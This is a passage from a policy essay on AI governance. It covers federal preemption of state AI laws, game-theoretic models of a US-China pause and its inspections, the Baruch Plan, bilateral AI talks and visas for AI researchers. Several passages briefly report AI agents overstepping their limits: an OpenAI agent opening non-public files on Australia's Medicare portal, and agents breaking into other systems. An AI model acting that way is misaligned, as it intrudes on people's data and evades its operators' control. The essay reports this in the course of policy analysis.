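Technology companies have pressed Congress to override state AI laws so that they have only one set of rules to follow. The Senate refused in July 2025, voting 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

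Federal pressure has affected the states even though the order did not overturn any law by itself. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill with duties similar to California's. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Colorado replaced its broader AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department.

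In July, the FTC asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override some conflicting state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC can override state laws without Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

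Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an attempt by House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, to write a federal law. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The original version would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the state laws.

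Trahan is now rewriting the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that her outline of 19 November would leave stricter state laws in force and override only weaker ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not accepted the changes.

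The Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A strict AI law would need votes from at least four Republican senators, or from about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican House members if Trump vetoed it. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House includes members of both parties, so a law is possible but far from certain.

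The two leading developers want different federal laws. OpenAI would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, but CAISI could only recommend changes. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the company could release the model anyway. Once this system was in place, Congress would override state laws on the same risks. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants rules closer to US aircraft regulation. Qualified outsiders would test large models for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and for the ability to automate AI research. The government could block or reverse a release, with safeguards against political favouritism.

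Khan's main objection to OpenAI's plan is that Congress could override California's working law before the federal system is ready to replace it. Congress can do so in a day, but CAISI needs years to build the tests and hire the staff. If an evaluator has a deadline and no power to block, its effectiveness also depends on its budget, because a company can wait for an overworked agency to run out of time.

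A federal minimum would remove many of the differences between state rules while leaving states free to go further and to respond to new risks. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, opposed a three-year override on the grounds that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Industry has a fair point about consistency. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a debate in December that conflicting state rules are hardest on small businesses, though the frontier laws apply mainly to very large companies.

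### Would safety rules hand the race to China?

Opponents of regulation often argue that any rule binding only American companies helps China. The National Interest's *The Threat of “AI Safety” to American AI Leadership* made this argument soon after President Biden issued his 2023 order on AI, saying that stifling American innovation would let adversaries challenge or surpass the United States. It did not estimate how long the rules would delay American companies.

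Events since then have not supported the warning. Biden's order, which stayed in force until January 2025, required developers to tell the government about very large training runs and share safety test results. American developers led throughout that period and were still several months ahead in 2026, when California's law was in force. Their lead might have been longer without these rules, but any loss was too small to change who was ahead.

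How much time a rule costs depends on what it requires:

- Publishing a safety framework and reporting accidents takes staff time but does not stop research. California's 15 days are a deadline for a report, not a waiting period.
- A 30-day review before release would delay an American model by up to a month, or 12 to 25 per cent of a lead of four to eight months. If every model had the same review, the American schedule would move back by one month in total, not by another month each time.
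- A power to block a release could cost weeks or much longer. The order against Anthropic lasted 18 days.
- A long compulsory pause could use up the whole lead, and would be meant to slow research down.

A delayed release also delays some of China's progress, because Chinese developers can't distil a model until they can use it. Meanwhile, the American laboratory can keep working on its next model. But a review could slow research as well as sales if it kept employees from using their newest model, because AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies, according to Amodei.

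The CCIA's chief economist has produced a larger figure, estimating that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster use of AI across the economy, and the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. Even if it is right, it measures how quickly American businesses adopt AI, not how far American developers are ahead of Chinese ones.

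China regulates its developers too. Since August 2023 it has required many public chatbots and similar services to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. These rules mostly concern political content, so they do little to prevent loss of control of AI. But Chinese companies have narrowed the gap with US companies while following them.

The worry about China is therefore a weak argument against reporting rules, a moderate one against short reviews, and a strong one against a long pause that applies only to American companies. Opponents have a better argument when they object to badly designed rules, which would be a problem even if China had no AI industry. Amodei accepts that regulators often lack the information they need, and that a law written before anyone understands a danger can create pointless work and miss the real risk.

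### What can other governments do?

A country without a frontier laboratory can still set conditions for selling AI models to its people. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its strictest rules apply to developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which is presumed for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. These developers must test their models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

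Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the EU market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

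The EU can punish American companies much more severely than any American state can under that state's own frontier AI law. Several US developers have signed the EU's code of practice, which explains how to comply with its AI rules. A company that has written a safety framework for Europe can use most of it elsewhere, which gives people outside the EU some protection.

The European Union can set conditions for selling a model in Europe, but it has no authority over the American sites where companies develop them. A company could respond to EU rules by releasing a model later in Europe or not releasing it there at all. The European Commission can't send officials into an American data centre without American consent, and it has little power over a model that a laboratory uses only for its own research. Other countries could apply pressure through the supply chain, since ASML in the Netherlands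 makes chipmaking machines and TSMC in Taiwan makes chips, but cutting off chips would be a blunt response to a single unsafe model.

An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australia can apply its own criminal and privacy laws to an intrusion like this, but most of the evidence of what the agent did, and why, is in an American company's records. Unless its own security staff notice the intrusion, a foreign government learns of it only when the company chooses to disclose it. Under the American state laws, companies report incidents to state officials, and nothing in those laws guarantees that a foreign victim will hear about them.

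The June order against Anthropic showed another kind of dependence. After the US government gave the company an instruction about foreigners, customers around the world lost access to two of the most capable models for over two weeks, and governments outside the United States had no part in the decision.

### One chance to get the rules right

Suppose, for illustration, that any government has a 50 per cent chance of passing a good safety law. If one country hosts every frontier developer, there is a 50 per cent chance that a good law covers them all, and otherwise none are covered. If three countries host them and decide independently, the chance that all three pass a good law is 12.5 per cent (0.5³), but the chance that at least one does is 87.5 per cent.

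Whether it is safer for one country or several to host advanced AI development depends on the danger. If a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe, every developer needs to be under a good law, so one host is better. Several hosts are better if one careful government could find a problem and warn the rest, or show that a rule works. Governments also copy one another, so the two arrangements differ less than you would expect from the number of governments involved.

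A good federal law would cover nearly all the developers at the frontier, and US officials could enforce it where the models are trained. It would not bind the developers closest behind them, which are in China. As long as Congress passes no such law, California's fines and the EU's control of its market are only partial substitutes, and neither can stop a dangerous training run in the United States.

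## Does an American lead help or hinder agreement with China?

American law can't bind Chinese developers, so only an agreement between the two countries could slow both of them at once. In Gan's model of a leading country and a follower, a joint pause of 12 months leaves a 27 per cent chance of a global catastrophe, only slightly below the 29 per cent if the leader pauses alone. But a joint pause can last longer, and the chance falls to 7 per cent with a pause of 24 months and 2.3 per cent with one of 36.

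These figures depend on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both countries' AI. If the danger from the follower's AI continues, a 24-month joint pause leaves a 79 per cent chance of catastrophe.

### What the leader can offer and what the follower would give up

An American lead gives Washington something to trade. It could allow more chip sales to China, share safety research, or give Chinese companies access to American models. A lead also gives Washington time to respond to cheating. If Chinese developers are months behind, a secret Chinese project would need months to overtake American models, so inspectors wouldn't have to catch it immediately.

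Being ahead may also make American leaders more willing to talk with China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks President Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve discussions about AI.

But a leader that expects to win has less reason to accept limits. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* how popular the idea of winning has become in Washington. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first, and Trump has since said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

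A pause would require China to accept still being behind when development resumed, and to trust the United States not to exploit its better models in the meantime. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. A lead of a few months may therefore tempt the United States to keep racing without discouraging China from doing the same.

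It is also unclear how much China would give up for American chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s. But the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told NDTV, in *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, that it was very important for China to prevent further export controls. Beijing can offer relief of its own, because it has only suspended its ban on exporting gallium and other minerals to the United States.

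A growing American lead could frighten China as well as persuade it. Rendall and colleagues warn that very advanced AI might let a country find a rival's missile submarines or build a near-perfect missile defence, so that the rival's nuclear weapons no longer deterred an attack. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would prevent this. Even if he is right, leaders who believed they were about to lose their deterrent might act rashly in a crisis.

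### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Gan's example is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither competed. In each cell, the first number is the value to the United States and the second is the value to China.

| | China pauses | China advances |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| United States advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

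Gan gives survival a value of 1 and control over the future a value of 4, which the countries share equally if both advance or both pause. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A country that advances alone has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, so its expected payoff is 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

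The United States gets a higher payoff by advancing, whether China pauses (3.2 instead of 2.5) or advances (1.0 instead of 0.6). China faces the same choice, so without an agreement both advance and get 1.0 each.

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, argued in Time magazine in 2023 that AI is not an arms race of this kind, because a country could win and then lose control of what it had built. Gan's example also stops being such a race if advancing alone carries a 35 per cent risk instead of 20 per cent. Advancing alone would then be worth 0.65 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.45, slightly less than the 2.5 from a joint pause, so each country would prefer to pause as long as the other did. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts.

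Where the change happens depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose that winning safely is better than a joint pause by 1 unit, and a catastrophe is worse than a joint pause by k units. If p is the chance of catastrophe, advancing alone pays only when:

(1 − p) × 1 > p × k, which means p < 1 ÷ (1 + k)

If a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the temptation disappears once the risk of catastrophe passes 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 per cent.

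A third possibility is a game of chicken, in which a race between two countries is so much more dangerous than an advance by one that a country may prefer to stay paused even after it catches the other cheating.

| Game | Best choice if the rival pauses | Best choice if the rival advances | What an agreement needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Advance | Advance | Detection and a threat to resume |
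| Stag hunt | Pause | Advance | Assurance that the rival is pausing |
| Chicken | Advance | Pause | A way to make the threat to resume believable |

The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the leaders on both sides think the danger is modest compared with the prize. Trump appears to think so. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he called the technology "almost completely good" in November, but added that it needed careful watching. If American or Chinese leaders became more worried about loss of control, an agreement would be easier to keep, even if the size of the lead stayed the same.

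### Why an agreement can run out of time

Gan asks how long two countries in a prisoner's dilemma could sustain a pause with inspections. Both stop improving their models but keep installing chips, so their computing power doubles every six months and reaches 16 times its starting level after two years. The gap between their models stays the same, but a secret project could now close it faster. In Gan's example, the time the follower would need to reach the level where the leader stopped falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years.

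That time is also how long the leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own research. If inspections produce on average m findings per month about a secret project, the chance of catching it within w months is 1 − e^(−m×w). Two conditions then decide whether the pause holds:

- Inspections must be frequent enough that cheating doesn't pay. With the payoffs in the table, this requires m to be at least ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ÷ w, or 0.383 ÷ w.
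- Inspections must be cheap enough that both countries still prefer the agreement to a race. The agreement gains each country 1.5, and inspections cost each of them 27 × m, so m can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056.

Together these conditions require a response time of at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, which is about 6.9 months.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Findings needed per month | Would both countries pay for it? |
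|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

The pause holds until month 18.9. If inspections cost half as much, it holds until month 31.8, and if they cost twice as much, it can't begin. If the leader needs two months to restart its research, the pause holds only until month 10.9. Computing power doubling every three months instead of six has the same effect.

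An agreement can also last longer if both countries commit to the same safety research and inspectors verify it, because the pause becomes safer and therefore more valuable to both. The limit then moves from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the exact dates mean little. The result is very different with the catastrophe risks from his own physical model. A race begun at the start of the pause would then be so dangerous that the leader wouldn't carry out its threat to resume. The threat would become believable only after about six months of joint safety research, and the agreement would hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

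The standard for successful deterrence is also low. At the start of the pause, the cheapest inspections that would deter cheating would miss a secret project 68 per cent of the time. The expected loss from getting caught would still outweigh the gain from cheating, but few governments would accept those odds. Reducing the chance of a miss to 10 per cent would require inspectors to be about six times as effective, which would cost more than three times what either country would pay in this example.

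Finally, the model assumes that overtaking the leader's frozen frontier is enough to gain a strategic advantage. In the same example, a follower that cheated from the first day would still reach the end of the dangerous period after the leader. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating.

Still, an agreement that checks only how good each country's models are would miss the growing danger from idle or redirected chips. In Gan's equations, the response time shrinks only because research capacity grows, so a limit on new chips would stop it from shrinking, though better research methods could make it shrink again.

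### An equal rival is harder to police

Some people expect equals to reach an agreement more easily, since neither side would be accepting second place. Gan's model supports part of this argument.

If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than either country would pay for, so an agreement could start only if inspections became much cheaper. If the two countries' models were also equally good, a secret project would be ahead from its first day. Whether a pause could work would then depend on how large a secret advantage had to be before it mattered. If the advantage had to equal 12 months of full-speed work, the pause could hold until month 12.4, but if six months were enough, the pause could not begin.

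Equality helps in dividing the benefits. Gan's main example assumes that each country would win half of the control in an open race. If the leader would win 55 per cent, the limit moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8, and at 60 per cent it moves to month 2.9. At 65 per cent, by the same formulas, the pause could not begin. A follower that expects a small share gets less from the agreement and has more to gain by cheating.

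An American lead gives the United States more time to respond if China cheats on an agreement, but it also gives China a stronger reason to cheat. The United States could keep that extra time and weaken China's reason to cheat by offering it a larger share of the benefits than it could win by racing, for example through guaranteed access to the leading models. It would be hard to gain support for this in Washington, where many people want the lead in order to beat China.

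### Does it help to know who is ahead?

Inspectors who verify a pause will learn how capable each country's models are. Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race suggested that such knowledge makes racing more dangerous on average. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) study the same problem when states are unsure of each other's capabilities. They also vary how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small advantage improves a country's chance of winning.

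In this model, countries have more reason to cut corners on safety if they learn they are nearly level, and both have less reason if they learn that one is far ahead. The gain from cutting corners also depends on decisiveness, or how much a lead improves the chance of winning. A country would gain little by skipping safety tests if being slightly ahead raised its chance of winning only from 50 to 55 per cent, but the temptation would be much greater if the same lead raised it to 95 per cent.

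In Armstrong and colleagues' two-team example, knowing the size of the lead can make disaster more or less likely. The chance of disaster is 50 per cent if nobody knows any team's capability. If everyone knows that the lead is 0.05, the chance rises to 90 per cent, because the leader can keep its safety at only 0.1. If the known lead is 0.45, the chance falls to 10 per cent. Knowing the lead makes the race safer whenever the lead is above 0.25, but leads that large occur in only a quarter of cases.

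For the United States and China, this suggests that inspections would calm the race if they revealed a wide gap, but might make it worse if they revealed a narrow one and there was no agreement to slow down. Inspections during a working pause are different because they also reassure each side that the other has stopped. However, AI can't be counted like missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, so the two governments could see the same evidence and disagree about who was ahead.

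Gan leaves out another drawback of inspections. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre is not training a new model may also learn how the company trains its models. The leader has more methods to protect, so it has more reason to keep inspectors out.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In 1946 the United States had a much larger lead in nuclear weapons than it has in AI today. No other country had the atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union would not test one for another three years. If a lead makes an agreement easier to reach, 1946 should have been a good time to reach one.

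On 14 June, Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from the uranium mines onwards, and inspect all countries. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto its own punishment.

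Five days later, the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban the bomb, destroy existing weapons within three months of the ban taking effect, and discuss controls afterwards. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping its veto. In December, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the plan was never adopted.

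The Soviets had several reasons to refuse. The Americans would keep their bombs while inspectors examined Soviet territory, and only the Americans would know how to build more if the agreement collapsed. Countries friendly to the United States would probably control the new authority. Stalin was already building a bomb and might not have accepted any terms that stopped him. The Americans had little interest in giving up their advantage early. President Truman told Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure nobody else could arm.

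This case fits both parts of the argument against a lead, since the leader wanted to keep its advantage until the end and the follower would not agree to remain behind. But it is only one case, and Stalin's intentions make it hard to know whether a more generous offer would have succeeded.

Later agreements suggest that verification may matter more than the balance of power. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, although the Americans had several times as many warheads. Each could detect such tests from outside the other's territory. They did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when their arsenals were more evenly matched and each could count the other's missile silos by satellite.

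The comparison with AI fails in several respects:

- The Soviet Union had no bomb in 1946, whereas China already has strong AI models and would keep them during a pause.
- Nobody expected a bomb to escape its owner's control. Both countries have more to fear from their own AI, which makes an agreement more attractive.
- A uranium enrichment plant has few uses, but a data centre can serve customers one day and train a new model the next. This makes AI harder to verify.
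- The US government owned its bombs. American companies own the leading AI models, so the government would have to restrain them before it could promise anything to China.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project has proposed an agreement called Plan A. As Gan describes it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). They would keep developing AI until it reached the level of top human experts in 2035, pause there, and resume in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only in audited clusters. Each country would open its research to the other.

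Unlike the Baruch Plan, this one asks both countries to accept inspection on the same terms, and China would have six years to catch up before the pause. But the pause would last 60 months, nearly twice as long as the best case in Gan's example. It would also begin with more capable models than Gan's pause, and since better models speed up AI research, a secret project could probably advance faster.

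Counting chips would help verify an agreement, especially if the countries agreed to stop adding them. Because so few companies make advanced chips, inspectors could track new supplies at the factory. Open research would make it harder to hide a breakthrough, but it would also give China American methods. The United States would be reducing its lead to gain trust, and would have to be sure of the inspections first.

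### Would a Chinese-led frontier be less safe?

The case for pursuing an American victory rather than an agreement depends partly on whether Chinese developers would be more dangerous in the lead than American ones. China's binding rules for chatbots mostly concern political content, but the government has published nonbinding guidance on wider dangers. A national standards committee issued an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, and the second version, a year later, gave more attention to loss of control.

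Chinese companies have made voluntary promises too. Z.ai joined American laboratories in signing safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments on testing and transparency. Judging by Anthropic's count of published safety evaluations, few have shown publicly what they did afterwards.

There is fairly good evidence that Chinese developers do too little to prevent misuse of their models. Safeguards on models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI proved weak in government tests, and users can remove them altogether once the weights are public. Bessent has called Chinese models "dangerous" and said attackers are using them, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The article gives no details, however, and Bessent was also defending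 the American lead.

There is much less evidence about loss of control. The known serious failures of 2026 happened at American companies, but we know about them because the companies disclosed them or the victims noticed. Chinese companies may have had fewer failures or kept them secret. Chinese journalists and employees also have less freedom to expose a company, which would matter more if that company led the world. However, the Chinese government could order a developer to stop without waiting for a legislature or a court.

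The current behaviour of Chinese companies, as followers, is also a poor guide to what they would do if they led. Publishing weights helps a follower attract users, but a company with the best model might prefer to keep it closed, as American companies do. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint to beat China could provoke it into racing.

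### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and opened a new dialogue in 2026 as part of their trade negotiations. They held the first session during trade talks in the United States in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the session.

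During Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, the two countries agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

The incident channel could help in a case like the attack on Hugging Face. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington would need a quick way to convince Beijing that nobody had ordered it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted by VOA, says each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on which incidents to pass on. The United States has no such general federal requirement. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether the text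 defines an "incident" and who would answer at each end.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times reports that Bessent had hoped to exchange methods for pre-release testing of advanced models. After the meeting, he said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. According to Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

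VOA notes that the military understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice. UDN reported that the governments had confirmed the next AI dialogue for 27 November. The leaders also expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

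None of these terms requires either country to slow down, disclose its computing power or admit inspectors. Washington has not publicly offered to relax its chip controls in return for limits on AI, and it tightened its restrictions on rented computing power on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The administration seems to see the lead more as an alternative to a binding agreement than as a way to get one.

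The talks show that competition and export controls have not prevented limited cooperation. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, but he expects talking to help each government understand the risks.

### What other countries want

Most countries have no frontier developer to protect, and their governments have pressed for both access to AI and protection from it. In 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions without a vote, an American one on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop their own capacity, which suggests that many governments saw no need to choose between the two aims.

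Members of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) also discussed the safe deployment and responsible use of AI before the Shenzhen summit, according to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*. That account comes from Chen Xu, the Chinese official who chaired the discussions, and it mentions no limits on frontier development.

An agreement between Washington and Beijing could leave countries outside it exposed. The September terms provide for the two governments to inform each other, but as announced, they would not have required anyone to warn Australia when an OpenAI agent broke into a health portal there.

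The United States and China would need help from other countries to enforce a pause. Chinese companies have rented computing power in Malaysia and elsewhere in Asia, so inspectors who visited only American and Chinese data centres could miss a secret training run. Tracking new chips would require cooperation from Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, whose companies make the chips, the memory and the chipmaking machines. These governments could ask for something in return, such as incident warnings or guaranteed access to the models the two powers keep.

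## Does admitting more foreign researchers make AI safer, or only faster?

Admitting more foreign researchers would probably lengthen the American lead, but it would also bring dangerous AI sooner. Which effect matters more depends mainly on what those researchers would otherwise have done and whether American companies would use a longer lead to be careful.

### Four effects of one more researcher

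When an AI researcher moves to the United States, safety can change in four ways:

- The American lead may grow, because an American laboratory gains someone whom a rival might have hired.
- The frontier may advance faster, because the researcher can now use far more chips than in almost any other country.
- Safety research may grow, if that is what the researcher works on.
- Secrets may become more or less likely to leak. The researcher could pass American methods to another country, but could also have taken valuable knowledge to a rival by moving there instead.

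One person rarely changes any of these noticeably, so the following example is about a large wave of migration. All its numbers are invented.

Suppose the United States would reach a dangerous capability, such as AI that can shut down a power grid without human help, in 36 months, and its rival would reach it in 42. Migration then makes American work 5 per cent faster and the rival's work take 5 per cent longer:

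- United States: 36 ÷ 1.05 = 34.3 months
- Rival: 42 × 1.05 = 44.1 months

The American lead grows from 6 to 9.8 months, but the danger arrives 1.7 months sooner.

If American companies never pause, everyone simply has 1.7 months less to prepare. If they stop just short of the dangerous capability and wait until the rival is about to reach it, the danger arrives after 44.1 months instead of 42, which is a gain of 2.1 months. Most companies would do something in between. If they spend a share f of their lead waiting, the danger arrives after:

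- 36 + 6f months without migration
- 34.3 + 9.8f months with migration

The two are equal when f is about 0.45, so migration delays the danger only if companies spend more than about 45 per cent of their lead waiting. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 used 6 to 12 per cent of the American lead. If companies spent 10 per cent of their lead waiting, migration would bring the danger forward by 1.3 months.

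However, some months of delay are worth more than others, and AI Futures Project considers late ones the most valuable. If each month of waiting counted as two ordinary months of preparation, companies would have to give up only about 22 per cent of their lead for migration to help.

### What the newcomers would otherwise have done

The result also changes if the rival copies American progress, or if the newcomers would not otherwise have worked for the rival. In the table, "copies half" means the rival's work speeds up by 2.5 per cent, half the American increase.

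| Case | US arrives (months) | Rival arrives (months) | Lead (months) | Share of the lead that must go on waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No migration | 36.0 | 42.0 | 6.0 | – |
| Newcomers would have worked for the rival | 34.3 | 44.1 | 9.8 | 45% |
| The same, but the rival copies half of the American speed-up | 34.3 | 43.0 | 8.7 | 63% |
| Newcomers would not have worked on AI | 34.3 | 42.0 | 7.7 | 100% |
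| The same, but the rival copies half of the American speed-up | 34.3 | 41.0 | 6.7 | Even the whole lead is too little |
| Newcomers would have worked for the rival, and they replace other staff in the US | 36.0 | 44.1 | 8.1 | None |

Admitting a foreign researcher who would otherwise have gone into banking makes AI arrive sooner without slowing China. Hiring someone who would otherwise have joined a Chinese laboratory does slow China, so it adds the most to the American lead. But Chinese researchers are also the ones security officials most want to keep out.

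The last row is the best case, because the rival slows down and the United States does not speed up. Doran and colleagues found that extra H-1B workers displaced others at the same company, which gives this case some support, but leading AI researchers are much harder to replace.

### If the newcomers work on safety

The example so far assumes that all the newcomers work on capabilities. Suppose researchers would need 40 months to learn how to control the dangerous capability. Without migration, the world would face that capability for four months before the controls were ready.

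- If the newcomers make only capability research 5 per cent faster, the dangerous period grows to 5.7 months.
- If they make both kinds of research 5 per cent faster, it lasts 3.8 months.
- If they make only safety research 5 per cent faster, it falls to 2.1 months.

Speeding up capabilities and safety research equally hardly makes AI safer. But fewer people work on safety, so it would take far fewer newcomers to speed it up by the same proportion. If 3,000 people worked on capabilities and 300 on safety, a 5 per cent increase would mean 150 newcomers in capabilities but only 15 in safety. A visa for a safety researcher could therefore do much more good than a visa for an AI researcher chosen at random.

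The two kinds of research overlap, though. Some of the methods that make chatbots follow instructions were developed partly to make AI safer, and they also made chatbots much easier to sell. A safety researcher can also change jobs after arriving.

### How many people work on AI safety, and where?

Only rough figures exist for the size of the safety workforce. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) reports that frontier companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security. Others work at universities, at federally funded research centres such as RAND and MITRE, and at specialised non-profits such as Redwood Research.

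The national origins of these safety researchers are less clear. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, and notes that individual companies do not publish such figures. The estimate covers AI researchers in general, and safety researchers may have a different mix of nationalities. If the mix is similar, visa rules affect most of the safety field.

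Visa rules probably restrict small safety organisations more than large companies. Many people enter AI safety through fellowships that last a few months, but an H-1B requires an employer with a specialised job to fill. Someone who finishes a fellowship and wants to start an independent project may have no employer to sponsor them.

Non-profit research organisations can at least avoid the H-1B lottery, but a group that mainly trains people or campaigns may not qualify for that exemption. Money is a bigger problem. The proposed OPT fees would total $100,000 over three years, or about $33,000 a year. That would add a third to the cost of a junior researcher on $100,000 at a non-profit, but less than 7 per cent to the cost of an engineer on $500,000 at a large laboratory. (Both salaries are only illustrations.)

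*Trump's immigration policies may threaten American AI leadership* (Wang and Turner Lee, 2025) reports that 60 per cent of foreigners with American doctorates say they have difficulty staying in the country, compared with 12 per cent of doctorate holders in other countries. If these people can stay only by joining a company rich enough to sponsor them, fewer will be left to examine the companies' claims from outside.

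### What London offers instead

A safety researcher who can't work in California can do similar work in London. Google DeepMind has its headquarters there, and the British government's AISI tests both American and Chinese models. In *Skilled and Mobile*, a 2021 survey of 524 researchers with papers at two leading AI conferences, the United States was the most popular destination and the United Kingdom came second.

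Britain also has a High Potential Individual visa for graduates of top universities around the world, including 20 American ones. Applicants do not need a job offer, so the visa suits someone who wants to take a fellowship or start an organisation. Wang and Turner Lee quote a partner at a London immigration law firm who called Britain "a beneficiary of the failures of the U.S. system".

If a safety researcher goes to London, the United States loses an employee but may still benefit from the work. For example, laboratories everywhere can use a published method for monitoring AI agents. Refusing a safety researcher a visa therefore does less damage than it seems, as long as they stay in the field.

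The main exception is research on unreleased models, which requires a laboratory's permission and sometimes the US government's. The June 2026 order against Anthropic applied to foreigners everywhere, so a British researcher would have lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 whether in London or San Francisco.

### Who has stolen AI secrets?

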